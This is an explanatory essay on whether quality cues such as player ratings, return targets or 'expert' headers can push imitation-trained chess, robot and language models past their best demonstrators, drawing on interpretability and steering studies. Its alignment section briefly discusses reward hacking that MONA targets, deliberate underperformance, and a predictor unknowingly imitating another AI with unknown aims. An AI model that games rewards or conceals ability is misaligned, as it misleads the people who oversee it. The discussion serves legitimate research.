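Maia-2's design makes this result less surprising. The part of the network that first processes the board never receives the rating, and the later blocks add to its output rather than replace it. A low rating could therefore lower the probes' accuracy only by obscuring facts that the network had already extracted. Flat accuracy would be stronger evidence in a network that received the rating from the start.

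Other kinds of knowledge do vary with the rating. In an earlier study, Tang and colleagues trained probes to predict Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position from Maia-2's activations. After the layers that take the rating into account, these probes did better at higher ratings. Probes for whether a player has two bishops or can capture the opponent's queen showed no such trend, and both concepts are among the 172 in the newer study. The evaluation was also harder to predict after those layers than before them. Tang and colleagues suggest that the layers may be adjusting for human imperfection.

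None of the 172 concepts requires looking ahead. A weak player often sees that a piece is under attack but misjudges the position after an exchange. A low rating may affect this kind of knowledge most, and Jiao and colleagues leave it to future work.

### Recovering the stronger move

Jiao and colleagues tested whether the retained information could support better moves by retraining only Maia-2's output layer, which turns the final activations into a score for each move. This layer has 8.2% of the parameters. Everything before it stayed fixed, so the activations did not change. They trained a separate output layer for each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions. The target was always the best move, which Maia-2 already played at its highest rating.

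They also tried steering with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found the features that best tracked each concept and multiplied their strength by 2 to 20, without retraining Maia-2. The table shows how often Maia-2 chose the best move in new positions.

| Rating in the input | Original | Features amplified | Output layer retrained |
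|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The original accuracy in the lowest band is low because Jiao and colleagues selected positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at its lowest rating, but the improvement to 82.8% still needs an explanation. Layers trained only on activations from the highest rating reached 80.0% in the same band, so the improvement doesn't come mainly from fitting the new layers to low-rating activations.

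However, the choice of positions may have revealed part of the answer. For each concept, the researchers kept only positions where the best move acts on it. For example, one concept is that an opponent's piece on e5 has more attackers than defenders, and the best move may be to capture that piece. A new output layer could learn to favor captures on e5 regardless of the rest of the board and still do well on test positions selected in the same way.

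Such a shortcut would also explain why, on positions chosen for other concepts, the new layers scored below the original network on average in every band except the lowest. Jiao and colleagues take this as a sign that each layer had recovered the use of one specific concept rather than become stronger in general. Both explanations fit these scores. Testing the layers on positions where the piece on e5 can be captured but another move is better would help distinguish them, because a layer that had recovered real skill would not capture the piece.

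The steering result is smaller but in one respect more convincing, because the original output layer produced the better moves. Amplifying the relevant features raised accuracy in the lowest band to 42.7%, while amplifying random ones raised it only to 16.3%. Strengthening the information about a threat therefore changes the move, so that information isn't just present but unused. But steering has the same selection problem, because acting on the threat is the right choice in these positions. The result doesn't show that the network could tell when a threat matters while playing at a low rating.

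Neither intervention shows where the rating normally takes effect. Maia-2 uses the same output layer at every rating and does not feed the rating into it directly. The rating must therefore act through the earlier blocks, even though retraining the output layer can undo much of the rating's effect.

### Deeper computation in Maia-3

Litman looked at where in the network a move's score comes from. He used a version of Maia-3 with 23 million parameters and eight layers, each with 16 attention heads, which are components that pass information between squares. He ablated each of the 128 heads in turn at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much the raw score of a given move changed. The average depth of the computation is then

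average depth = Σ (layer × |change in score|) / Σ |change in score|

where the sums run over all the heads and the layers have numbers from 0 to 7.

The main test used forks in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once. Litman's main figures cover only positions where the fork was Maia-3's top move at every rating, so a change of move can't explain the result. Between ratings of 700 and 2500, the average depth rose by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 for pawn, bishop and rook forks. It rose at each of the 18 rating steps for all four pieces. More than half the increase for knight forks came between 700 and 1100, and about a tenth came above 2000.

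Higher ratings also make Maia-3 assign higher probabilities to strong moves, and this alone might have increased the depth. Litman checked moves that become less likely as the rating rises. The probability of the best alternative to the fork fell from 0.13–0.15 to 0.06–0.09, but the move's average depth rose by 0.22 to 0.29 layers. The depth of moves that gave away a piece rose by 0.21 to 0.32 layers. Depth therefore increased for every kind of move he measured, whether or not the move became more likely, and it increased more for forks.

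A check without ablation gave a similar result. Litman applied the output layer to activations from partway through the network and recorded where in the network the fork's score passed 75% of its final value. This happened deeper in the network at higher ratings.

The extra depth doesn't seem to come from looking more moves ahead. In chess puzzles, Litman compared how much depth increased for the solution and for the model's best other move. The difference between the two increases was about the same for checkmates in one, two and three moves.

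The average depth rises mainly because deeper heads gain influence. At least one important shallow head, in layer 2, had about the same effect on forks at every rating. For knight forks, the effects of one head in layer 5 and one in layer 7 grew four to eight times, until the two accounted for 30% of the total at a rating of 2500. In a made-up example, a head in layer 2 changes the score by 0.6 and a head in layer 5 changes it by 0.3, so the average depth, weighted by effect, is 3. If the deeper head's effect grows to 1.2, the average depth becomes 4, even though the shallow head's effect is still 0.6.

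This complicates the distinction between having knowledge and using it. A network could represent the positions of the king and queen at every rating, while the heads that help turn this into a knight fork have much less influence at 700. That would be a change in how the network uses the board facts. But "this knight move is a fork" is also information, and the network may well represent it more weakly at a low rating. The findings from Maia-2 and Maia-3 are compatible if low ratings preserve simple facts and weaken the later steps that turn them into moves. However, the two networks receive the rating in different ways, and no single experiment has tested both parts of this account.

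Ablation can also mislead about what a head does. In an earlier post, *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* (2026), Litman studied one head in a smaller Maia-3. Removing it lowered the score of knight forks by 2.78, while removing any other head in its layer changed the score by at most 0.14, which suggested that the head detected forks. But removing it barely affected pawn forks, and it raised the score of pointless knight moves by 0.78. Litman concluded that the head rates knight moves in general, largely by suppressing bad ones. The heads that gain influence at high ratings could likewise have a broader function than their effect on forks suggests. The link between depth and rating also doesn't show that deeper computation makes the moves better.

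### A skill estimate learned from moves alone

A network can also learn to estimate skill without receiving a rating. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a 50-million-parameter language model on 16 million Lichess games. The model processed each game as text, one character at a time, and the text included the moves but no ratings. A probe on the model's activations distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy.

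The same kind of probe was 69.3% accurate on a network with random parameters. This is a better baseline than 50%, because the moves contain evidence of skill that a probe can pick up even from an untrained network. The gap between the two figures suggests training taught the model to estimate skill, which helps it predict the next move.

To test whether the estimate affects play, Karvonen averaged the activations from 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average from 2,000 games by weak players. The result is a skill vector v. Steering replaces the activations x with

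x′ = x + αv

where a positive α pushes toward strong play and a negative one toward weak play. Each version of the model played 5,000 games against Stockfish at its lowest level, which Karvonen puts at a rating of about 1300. The table gives the model's score.

| Starting position | No steering | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

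Adding the vector in normal games was equivalent to a gain of about 23 rating points under the Elo formula, while subtracting it was equivalent to a loss of about 490. After random openings, adding it was equivalent to a gain of about 230 points.

Karvonen's explanation for the larger gain is that people who open with random moves are probably weak players, so a model that predicts game records will continue with weak play. The skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill, which supports this explanation. The random moves act as a low-quality cue, much like buggy code in a programming prompt, and the vector partly cancels it, restoring about half of the lost score. In the blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen says it is unclear whether the other half is missing because the model handles unfamiliar positions badly or because the vector is too crude.

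The gain in normal games was small for a different reason. The average training game was played at a level of about 1690, while Karvonen estimated the model's strength at around 1500. The model was already imitating players better than itself, so a higher skill estimate could add little. Even this gain may be slightly inflated, because Karvonen reported the best of the steering settings he tried.

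The large drop after subtracting the vector could partly reflect general disruption to the model, although it still made legal moves more than 98% of the time. Disruption can't easily explain why adding the vector improved play after random openings. Subtracting the vector hurt play more than adding it helped, which resembles the results for persona prompts, where novice personas lowered accuracy more than expert personas raised it.

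### The network sets the limit

None of these interventions made a network play well beyond the level it could already reach. The targets for Maia-2's new output layers were moves it already played at its highest rating, so the 82.8% measures how much of its best play can be recovered at a low rating. Karvonen's vector helped a lot when a strange opening had pushed the model below its usual level, and very little otherwise. These results are what one would expect if a cue can only give access to ability the network already has.

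Requesting the highest rating doesn't necessarily produce the best play a model is capable of. The model still imitates people, including their mistakes, and its activations might contain enough information to choose better moves than it plays at any rating. The experiments on Maia-2 don't show whether they do, because they excluded positions that the model gets wrong at every rating. Retraining the output layer on engine moves in those positions would be a good test. Additional computation can also raise the limit of a model's play, as search did for Allie.

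### Why language models may differ

Jiao and colleagues say their experiments don't establish that language models use the same mechanism as the chess model, so it is a conjecture that a chatbot with a novice persona also retains what it needs to give the expert answer. They also caution that weaker output need not mean deliberate concealment.

Maia-2 learned from about nine billion positions in games with measured ratings, while a phrase such as "You are a beginner" does not correspond to a measured skill level. Knowledge is also harder to check in language, because a probe requires reliable labels. A program can determine whether a rook is under attack, but there is no comparable list of facts for a question about tax law.

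Language models also write long answers, whereas Maia-2 and Maia-3 choose each move in a single pass. If a novice persona leads a language model to write a false first step, later steps may build on it. Probes might then detect the information needed for a correct answer at the start of the reply but not near the end.

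## Whether a cue can take output beyond the best human in the data

In the chess experiments, asking for stronger play brought out ability that the network already had. That ability can exceed that of everyone the network learned from. Zhang and colleagues, who coined the term transcendence, trained one chess model that played 450 to 500 rating points above the strongest players in its data. But the model had no quality cue in its input, and the same is true of most known cases. They depend on averaging many people's choices, on simulation or search, or on checking many attempts. A cue can improve some of these methods, but there is little evidence that it can replace them.

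### Why alignment researchers asked

Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems act as people intend. They have long disagreed about whether to train agents to imitate people or to train them on outcomes, by letting them try things and rewarding good results.

The case for imitation is mainly about safety. No human has ever taken control of all humanity, so an agent that did so would be a very poor imitation of a human. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that an advanced imitator could still cause human extinction and explain why they think each fails.

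Training on outcomes can find methods that no human demonstrator knew. If agents trained this way are much more capable than agents trained to imitate people, companies will want to use them even if the imitators are safer. A cue that worked well enough would remove this conflict between capability and safety. Developers could train an agent on human examples, ask it for something better than the best of them, and get results that keep up with those of agents trained on outcomes.

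However, the safety argument assumes that the agent stays close to what people do. This still holds fairly well for an agent that plays chess like a human but blunders less often, but not for one whose plans resemble nothing in its training data, even if its developers only trained it to imitate.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *How common is imitation?* (2016), pointed out that imitation was already a dominant way to train machine learning systems, such as translation systems that copy human translators and object recognition systems that copy human labelers. In *Against mimicry* (Arbital), an essay from his blog on AI control, he considered an agent that predicts what its user would do and then does it. If the user is bad at the task, Christiano thought, developers could have the agent imitate a user who has help from another AI. For example, someone who steers a robot arm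 joint by joint will be clumsy, but the same person could direct a program that handles the basic motions. This approach improves the demonstrator, whereas someone who uses a quality cue asks the model for better work than the demonstrator can do.

Christiano's main objection was that an imperfect imitator may copy the wrong things. In his example, a person stacks some blocks in about 3 seconds in 95% of trials and knocks them over in the other 5%. A robot can stack them only slowly, in 10 seconds, but it can knock them over just as a person does. If the robot knocks them over with probability q, the chance that it does the same thing as the person is

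0.95 · 0 + 0.05 · q

This is highest at q = 1, so the closest imitation is a robot that always fails. The user would prefer a slow success, which the person never demonstrated. A language model could have the same problem if it couldn't find a mathematician's short proof but could find a longer one that no mathematician would write. Christiano concluded that the sensible response was to go back to maximizing something, such as a rater's score for how well each action reproduces the intended behavior.

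Similarly, an approval-directed agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after careful thought, and takes the action with the highest estimate. It can take actions the overseer would never have thought of, and *Learn policies or goals* adds that it could adopt any technique that helps it find good actions. But the overseer has to recognize the actions as good, so a brilliant chess move that looks like a blunder gets a low rating. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano therefore says that such procedures can produce very sophisticated behavior only with bootstrapping, which means using each generation of agents to help train or oversee the next.

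Filan (2025) interviewed David Lindner of Google DeepMind about a related method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). MONA rewards an agent for actions that a human judges to be generally good, but not for what those actions lead to many steps later. This is meant to stop agents from learning multi-step plans that earn a high reward in ways the designers didn't want. Filan and Lindner discuss whether the method can produce smarter-than-human AI, since human judgment again sets the standard.

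In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger and colleagues give the prompt a larger role. They treat a language model as a predictor and propose to get useful work from it by carefully specifying the circumstances in which a text arises. They consider this the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman abilities from large language models, but warn that the model may predict another AI system's output without the user knowing.

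### Averaging out different people's mistakes

A model that has learned its data perfectly can't outperform its best demonstrator at a temperature of 1. Zhang and colleagues prove this for k demonstrators who contribute equally to every situation. The model draws each answer from their pooled answers, so its average reward is the average of theirs:

R(f̂) = (1/k) · [R(f₁) + … + R(f_k)] ≤ max over i of R(fᵢ)

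Lowering the temperature changes this because the model then nearly always gives the most common answer, as in a majority vote among the demonstrators. If they make different mistakes, each mistake gets only a few votes and the right answer wins. One demonstrator is enough if that person usually gives the right answer and makes mistakes at random.

The vote can also pool specialized knowledge. Suppose three experts each know one of three equally common topics perfectly and guess at random among ten answers on the other two. Each expert is right 40% of the time. On any question, the model gives the right answer a probability of (1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.4 and each wrong answer (0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.07. The model is therefore right 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, like each expert, but always right at a temperature near zero.

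The same procedure makes shared mistakes worse. If 55% of players fall for the same trap, a low-temperature model falls for it every time.

A cue could help a low-temperature model when the most common move in the data is wrong but most strong players find the right one. Suppose that in some position 30% of weak players find the right move and 70% fall for a trap, while 60% of strong players find the right move and 40% fall for the trap. With equal numbers of each, the right move has a probability of 45%, so the low-temperature model plays the wrong one. A rating cue that selects the strong players raises that probability to 60%. The low-temperature model then always plays the right move, so it does better than either group. This also requires the low temperature, because at a temperature of 1 the cued model would play the right move only 60% of the time, as the strong players do.

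A cue for the highest ratings doesn't seem to take output beyond the best human in the data. The chess model Allie played well below 2500 even when it had that rating in its input and always chose its most probable move.

Zhang and colleagues' own models had no ratings in their input. The researchers trained three models, each with 50 million parameters, on the moves and results of Lichess games from 2023, written out as text. They capped the players' ratings at 1000 for the first model, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. The models then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

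At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, though the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for the model capped at 1000. The model capped at 1500 didn't exceed its cap. These ratings are indirect because the researchers estimated Stockfish's strength from its games against Maia bots. An error in that estimate would affect the results for all three models.

Most of the gain seems to come from avoiding a few serious mistakes. Zhang and colleagues compared each move in 100 games by the model capped at 1000 with 100 moves sampled from the same model at a temperature of 1. The low temperature raised the average chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, from 37.8% to 39.95%, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's top move rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

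Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, players' choices varied less as the rating cap rose. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, while a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. This is plausible, since stronger players may make fewer random errors that can be averaged out and share more misconceptions. But the frequent positions were mostly from openings and endgames, so the measurements provide little evidence about the middle of the game, where many blunders happen.

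The network may also have been too small to do better. Karvonen's chess model was the same size and also played at around 1500, although its training games were of a higher standard on average. If that is roughly the limit for networks of this size, the model capped at 1500 would have failed however varied its data were. Training a larger network on the same games would help tell these explanations apart.

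Lowering the temperature also improved language models' answers on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test. This suggests that averaging works for text too, but the study compared the models with themselves at higher temperatures, not with the best human readers. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert couldn't devise. The chess models play moves that people already play, but make fewer mistakes than any one of those people.

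### Combining parts of different demonstrations

A model could also outperform its demonstrators by combining the good parts of different attempts, which reinforcement learning researchers call stitching. For example, one hiker might take a short path to a bridge and then get lost, while another reaches the bridge by a long detour but takes the best path from there. Joining the first hiker's path to the bridge with the second's path from it gives a better route than either hiker took.

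Return conditioning can't, in general, take output beyond the best human in the data. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Free from Bellman Completeness* that it can fail even when nothing happens by chance and the data include every action in every situation.

A small game shows the difficulty. A player moves twice, left or right each time. In game A, moving left earns a point on the first move and moving right earns a point on the second. In game B, moving right earns a point both times. The data for game A contain the sequences left-left and right-right, and the data for game B contain left-right and right-left. All four earn one point in total. For either game, a return-conditioned model gets these training examples:

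| Move | Points still to come | Action |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | Left |
| First | 1 | Right |
| Second | 0 | Left |
| Second | 1 | Right |

The best total is 2 in both games, but reaching it takes left then right in game A and right then right in game B. Since the examples are identical, a model asked for 2 points cannot determine which first move is correct. Whatever probabilities it gives the two moves, its average score will be at least half a point below the best in one of the games. Zhou and colleagues' theorem gives the same half-point shortfall for any return-conditioned method that uses only the current situation and the requested return.

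A second theorem covers Decision Transformers, return-conditioned models that use the same type of network as language models and can take earlier steps into account. The theorem holds if such a model responds to an unfamiliar request by mixing behavior from its training data. Both theorems show that failure occurs in some environments, so they don't rule out stitching in others.

In Zhou and colleagues' maze experiment, half of the runs in the training data reached the goal by a detour, and half started along the short route but never reached the goal. The best run had a return of 71.8, and a Decision Transformer trained on these runs averaged 57.2. Zhou and colleagues then trained one network to predict how the maze responds to actions and another to imitate the runs, and used both to simulate new runs. They kept the simulated runs with a higher predicted return than any real one and trained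 a return-conditioned model on those, which averaged 91.5. This model exceeded the original data because it was trained on better examples, produced by simulation and selection, not because it received a more ambitious request.

A return label can even hinder stitching. In one of the paper's simulated tasks, a robot has to open a drawer and take out an object. In some training runs the robot only opened the drawer, and other runs began with it already open. Imitation without a label succeeded 38% of the time, presumably because the model opened the drawer as in the first kind of run and then continued as in the second. The Decision Transformer never succeeded. Only taking out the object earned a reward, so every training run that started with a closed drawer had a return of 0, and the data contained no example of a closed drawer with a requested return of 1. The two methods also used different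 types of network, so the label may not explain the whole difference.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, attribute the limit to how the standard method updates the requested return. The standard method starts with a return that occurs in the data and subtracts each reward as it arrives, which ties the request to the total of some recorded attempt. Their method instead sets the requested return at every step to the best that any recorded attempt achieved from the current situation onward.

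In game A, the standard method uses a target of 1 point and always earns 1. The new method also starts with a target of 1, so it moves left or right with equal probability. It then keeps the target at 1, regardless of what it has already earned, and moves right. It earns 2 points half the time and 1 point otherwise, and its average of 1.5 is higher than the score of any attempt in the data. Liu and colleagues prove that their method never does worse than the standard one, and that a version that looks several steps ahead can find the best policy the data support.

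Most of the improvement comes from estimating what is achievable at each step, which a tag such as "10/10" at the top of a program doesn't do. The closest equivalent in the code experiments is the "good" marker that Korbak and colleagues put before each line. In principle, a model could use it to combine good lines from many programs, but they didn't compare the results with the best human programs.

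### Asking for more than anyone achieved

A user can also request a result better than any in the training data. This would work if the model had learned how behavior changes as results improve and could continue the trend.

Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested targets above the best return (total reward) in the training data, using simulated robots that learn to walk, hop or run. They compared the Decision Transformer with RvS, a simpler network that receives the current situation and a target average reward. RvS's results followed the target up to about the best return in the data. Above that, they could drop sharply, especially when most of the training runs were poor. The Decision Transformer's results stayed about level however high the target was.

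The Decision Transformer seems to be stable because it gives the target little weight. It can do this because it receives the situation and the target as separate tokens. Nguyen and colleagues merged the two into one token so that the network could no longer ignore the target, and its performance then also fell when the target was too high.

The best target for RvS also varied. On one dataset for the walking robot it was 80% of the highest return in the data, and on two others it was 100%. Asking for slightly less than the maximum can therefore work better than asking for the maximum.

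Nguyen and colleagues made both methods more reliable by giving good runs more weight in training. For RvS, they also raised the return labels on some of the best runs above anything in the data while keeping the actions the same, so the network learned to respond to out-of-range returns with actions from the best runs. When the researchers requested an expert's return, these changes raised RvS's average score from 64.6 to 76.5, and its score on the poorest data for the running robot from −0.4 to 40.4. These gains come from preventing a collapse in performance, and Nguyen and colleagues say it is still an open question whether strong performance beyond the data is possible.

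A model may still be able to extrapolate slightly beyond its data. If faster robots in the data lean further forward, a network asked for slightly more speed may make the robot lean further still and go faster, up to the point where it falls over. Writing and mathematics have fewer trends of this kind. Improving a good proof often takes a new idea, and there is no reason to expect the difference between mediocre and good proofs to suggest that idea. In chess, asking Allie to play at a 3500 rating raises the same problem, because its training never determined how it should respond to such a rating.

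A language model could extrapolate better from words than from numbers because it has learned what "better than" means in many contexts. It can interpret the tag "11/10" as "better than 10/10" even if it has never seen that tag. But interpreting the tag correctly doesn't give the model the ability to produce better output.

### Sampling many attempts and checking them

The comparison by Shypula and colleagues comes closest to showing a language model beating the best human results on record. Their model's average speedup was 9.64×, compared with 9.56× for the best human results. The model had no score tags, so the result doesn't depend on a quality cue.

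The model's speedup depends on how many attempts are sampled, averaging 3.02× with one attempt per program and 6.86× with eight. For the comparison with the best humans, the researchers drew 40 attempts for each of the 978 programs, 39,129 in all by their count, and took the fastest one for each problem. The programs covered only 41 problems, so the model had about 950 attempts per problem. The best human solutions came from 118,841 accepted submissions, or about 2,900 per problem.

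The model therefore needed about a third as many attempts as the humans, but every attempt began from a working program that a person had written. Contestants usually need only to meet a time limit, so many had little reason to make an accepted program faster. The fastest submission may therefore not be the fastest program that a good programmer could have written.

The difference between the two averages is also tiny, at about 0.08. If each of the 41 problems counted equally, a single problem on which the model's speedup was 3.3 points higher would account for all of it. The result is good evidence that the model matched the best submissions overall, but weak evidence that it surpassed them.

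A cue could have made the sampling more efficient. If each attempt has an independent probability p of producing a record program, the probability that at least one of k attempts does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each independent attempt has a probability p = 0.001 of success, the chance of at least one success is 4% with 40 attempts and 61% with 950. A cue that doubled p would raise these figures to 8% and 85%, about the same effect as doubling the number of attempts. If p is 10⁻¹², doubling it makes no practical difference. A cue might also make the attempts more alike, and then extra attempts would add less.

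Sampling works this well only if something can reliably pick out the best attempt. For program speed, a simulator and a set of tests can do this. For a business strategy or a philosophical argument, the judge may be no better than the model, and then more attempts mostly raise the chance of finding one that the judge wrongly rates highly.

Sampling and training on outcomes are also hard to separate. Shypula and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write new programs and optimized versions of them, and kept only the 1,485 pairs with a speedup of at least 5×. The record-setting model's training data included these pairs, so the model had already learned from an AI system's attempts, selected for their measured results.

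### A proof by a superhuman author

Suppose a user gives a base model the first page of a mathematics paper. The header describes the author as a better mathematician than any human, and the page states a famous unproved conjecture and ends with the word "Proof". What text should the model predict next?

A perfect predictor would consider who might have written the page and weigh each possibility:

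p(text | page) = Σ over authors of p(author | page) · p(text | author, page)

Most such pages would probably be fiction or the work of cranks. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% are fiction, 9% are by cranks and 1% are by a genuinely superhuman system whose proofs are correct 95% of the time. If the other authors never produce a correct proof, the predictor will write one in about 1% of its attempts. A predictor that models the world more accurately will give less weight to a boastful header.

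Evidence that the proof was checked would help more than stronger praise. Suppose the page also has a line stating that a proof-checking program has verified the proof, and this line appears on all of the genuine papers and 1% of the others. The genuine share then rises to 1/(1 + 0.99), or about 50%, and the rate of correct proofs rises to about 48%.

Both figures rest on the assumption that the predictor can write what a superhuman mathematician would. A real model may assign a high probability to the author being superhuman and still be unable to find the proof.

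Learning to predict text can lead to abilities beyond those of the people who wrote it. A person can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the factors. A model that predicts this text from left to right has to factor the product, which is much harder than multiplying the primes. *Imitation and justification* argues more generally that imitating human behavior may be harder than solving the problem at hand. A perfect predictor of human text would therefore have some superhuman abilities, and a well-chosen prompt could reveal them.

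However, training pushes a model toward these abilities only weakly, because texts with newly factored numbers are rare and the model can improve its predictions far more easily by learning grammar, facts and common arguments. If it has no method for factoring large numbers, mentioning a superhuman author in the prompt won't give it one.

A cue might take a model beyond the best human proofs if the model has learned what separates the work of students, professors and the greatest mathematicians, and can extend those differences further. This can't be ruled out, but the robot experiments give little support for it, and the most visible differences between these authors may be in style. If the model extended only those, its proof would be shorter and leave more steps to the reader, without containing a better idea.

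A more worrying reply, from Hubinger and colleagues' side, is that as AI systems improve, they will write more of the real texts that show superhuman ability. A good predictor would account for this, so a header that implies superhuman ability would increasingly lead it to imitate an AI author. That might improve the proof, but it would weaken the safety argument for imitation, because the model would no longer be predicting a human. The user would also have little control over which AI system the model imitated, or what aims that system had.

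The thought experiment is less relevant for post-trained models, which may already do their best work without such a header.

An experiment could use theorems proved too recently for their proofs to be in the training data. Researchers would compare headers that credit a student, an expert and a superhuman author, draw the same number of proofs for each, and check them with a formal proof checker. They would also need a header that mentions successful verification, to see whether evidence of a check helps more than praise. Success on these theorems wouldn't show that a model can exceed the best humans, since people have already proved them. But if the superhuman header did no better than the expert header, there would be little reason to expect much from it on open problems.

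### What training on outcomes and search add

Chess programs passed the best human players long ago. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Researchers can switch search on and off in chess programs, so chess gives some idea of where superhuman play comes from.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to imitate Stockfish. They had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million human games. The largest network learned to predict these estimates and played the move with the highest predicted chance, without search. This DeepMind network has a Lichess blitz rating of 2895, far above nearly all the players whose games supplied the positions.

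The network's demonstrator was Stockfish, though, not the human players, and the network didn't reach Stockfish's level. In a tournament among the programs, it was rated 2299, compared with 2711 for the version of Stockfish that labeled the data. Imitating Stockfish produced a very strong player because Stockfish was even stronger.

The tournament also included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, which learned through self-play, without human games as examples. Ruoss and colleagues tested each program's move predictions alone, its position evaluations alone, and the full program with 400 simulated continuations per move:

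| Program | Move predictions alone | Position evaluations alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

With search, AlphaZero was 693 points stronger than when it used only its move predictions, and 478 points stronger than when it used only its position evaluations. For Leela, the gains were 566 and 440 points. Without search, Leela's move predictions were about as strong as the network that imitated Stockfish, and its position evaluations were 119 points stronger than that network. AlphaZero without search was weaker than the imitator using either method. Training on outcomes can therefore match or exceed good imitation even without search, though these programs also differ in their networks and training data. It also doesn't require a strong player to imitate.

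AlphaZero also shows how a process that includes imitation can surpass every human. During training, search made the program stronger than its network alone, the network learned to predict the moves that search preferred, and the next search started from a better network. This resembles Christiano's proposal to imitate a person who has help from an AI. Progress continues as long as the help adds more strength than imitation loses. In the tournament, search added more points than the Stockfish imitator lost, but these figures come from different programs, so they don't predict what a particular combination would achieve.

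The results of the strongest language models of 2026 are harder to explain. Where these models outperform top human experts, their success could have several causes. Developers train them on human text, which lets them combine the knowledge of far more people than any expert has met, and then on tasks with checkable outcomes. The models also often reason at length or make many attempts before answering. The prompt may also call the model an expert, but a successful run with that prompt doesn't show that the label helped.

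Developers could test this by comparing a base model with versions of it trained on outcomes, giving each one attempt and then many, with and without the cue. The tasks would need reliable scoring and a known human record. If the base model reached that record with just the cue and a single attempt, imitation would have a much better chance of keeping up than the present evidence suggests. If reaching it took outcome training or large-scale search, developers who want the safety of imitation would have to rely on how they choose and assist the demonstrators.
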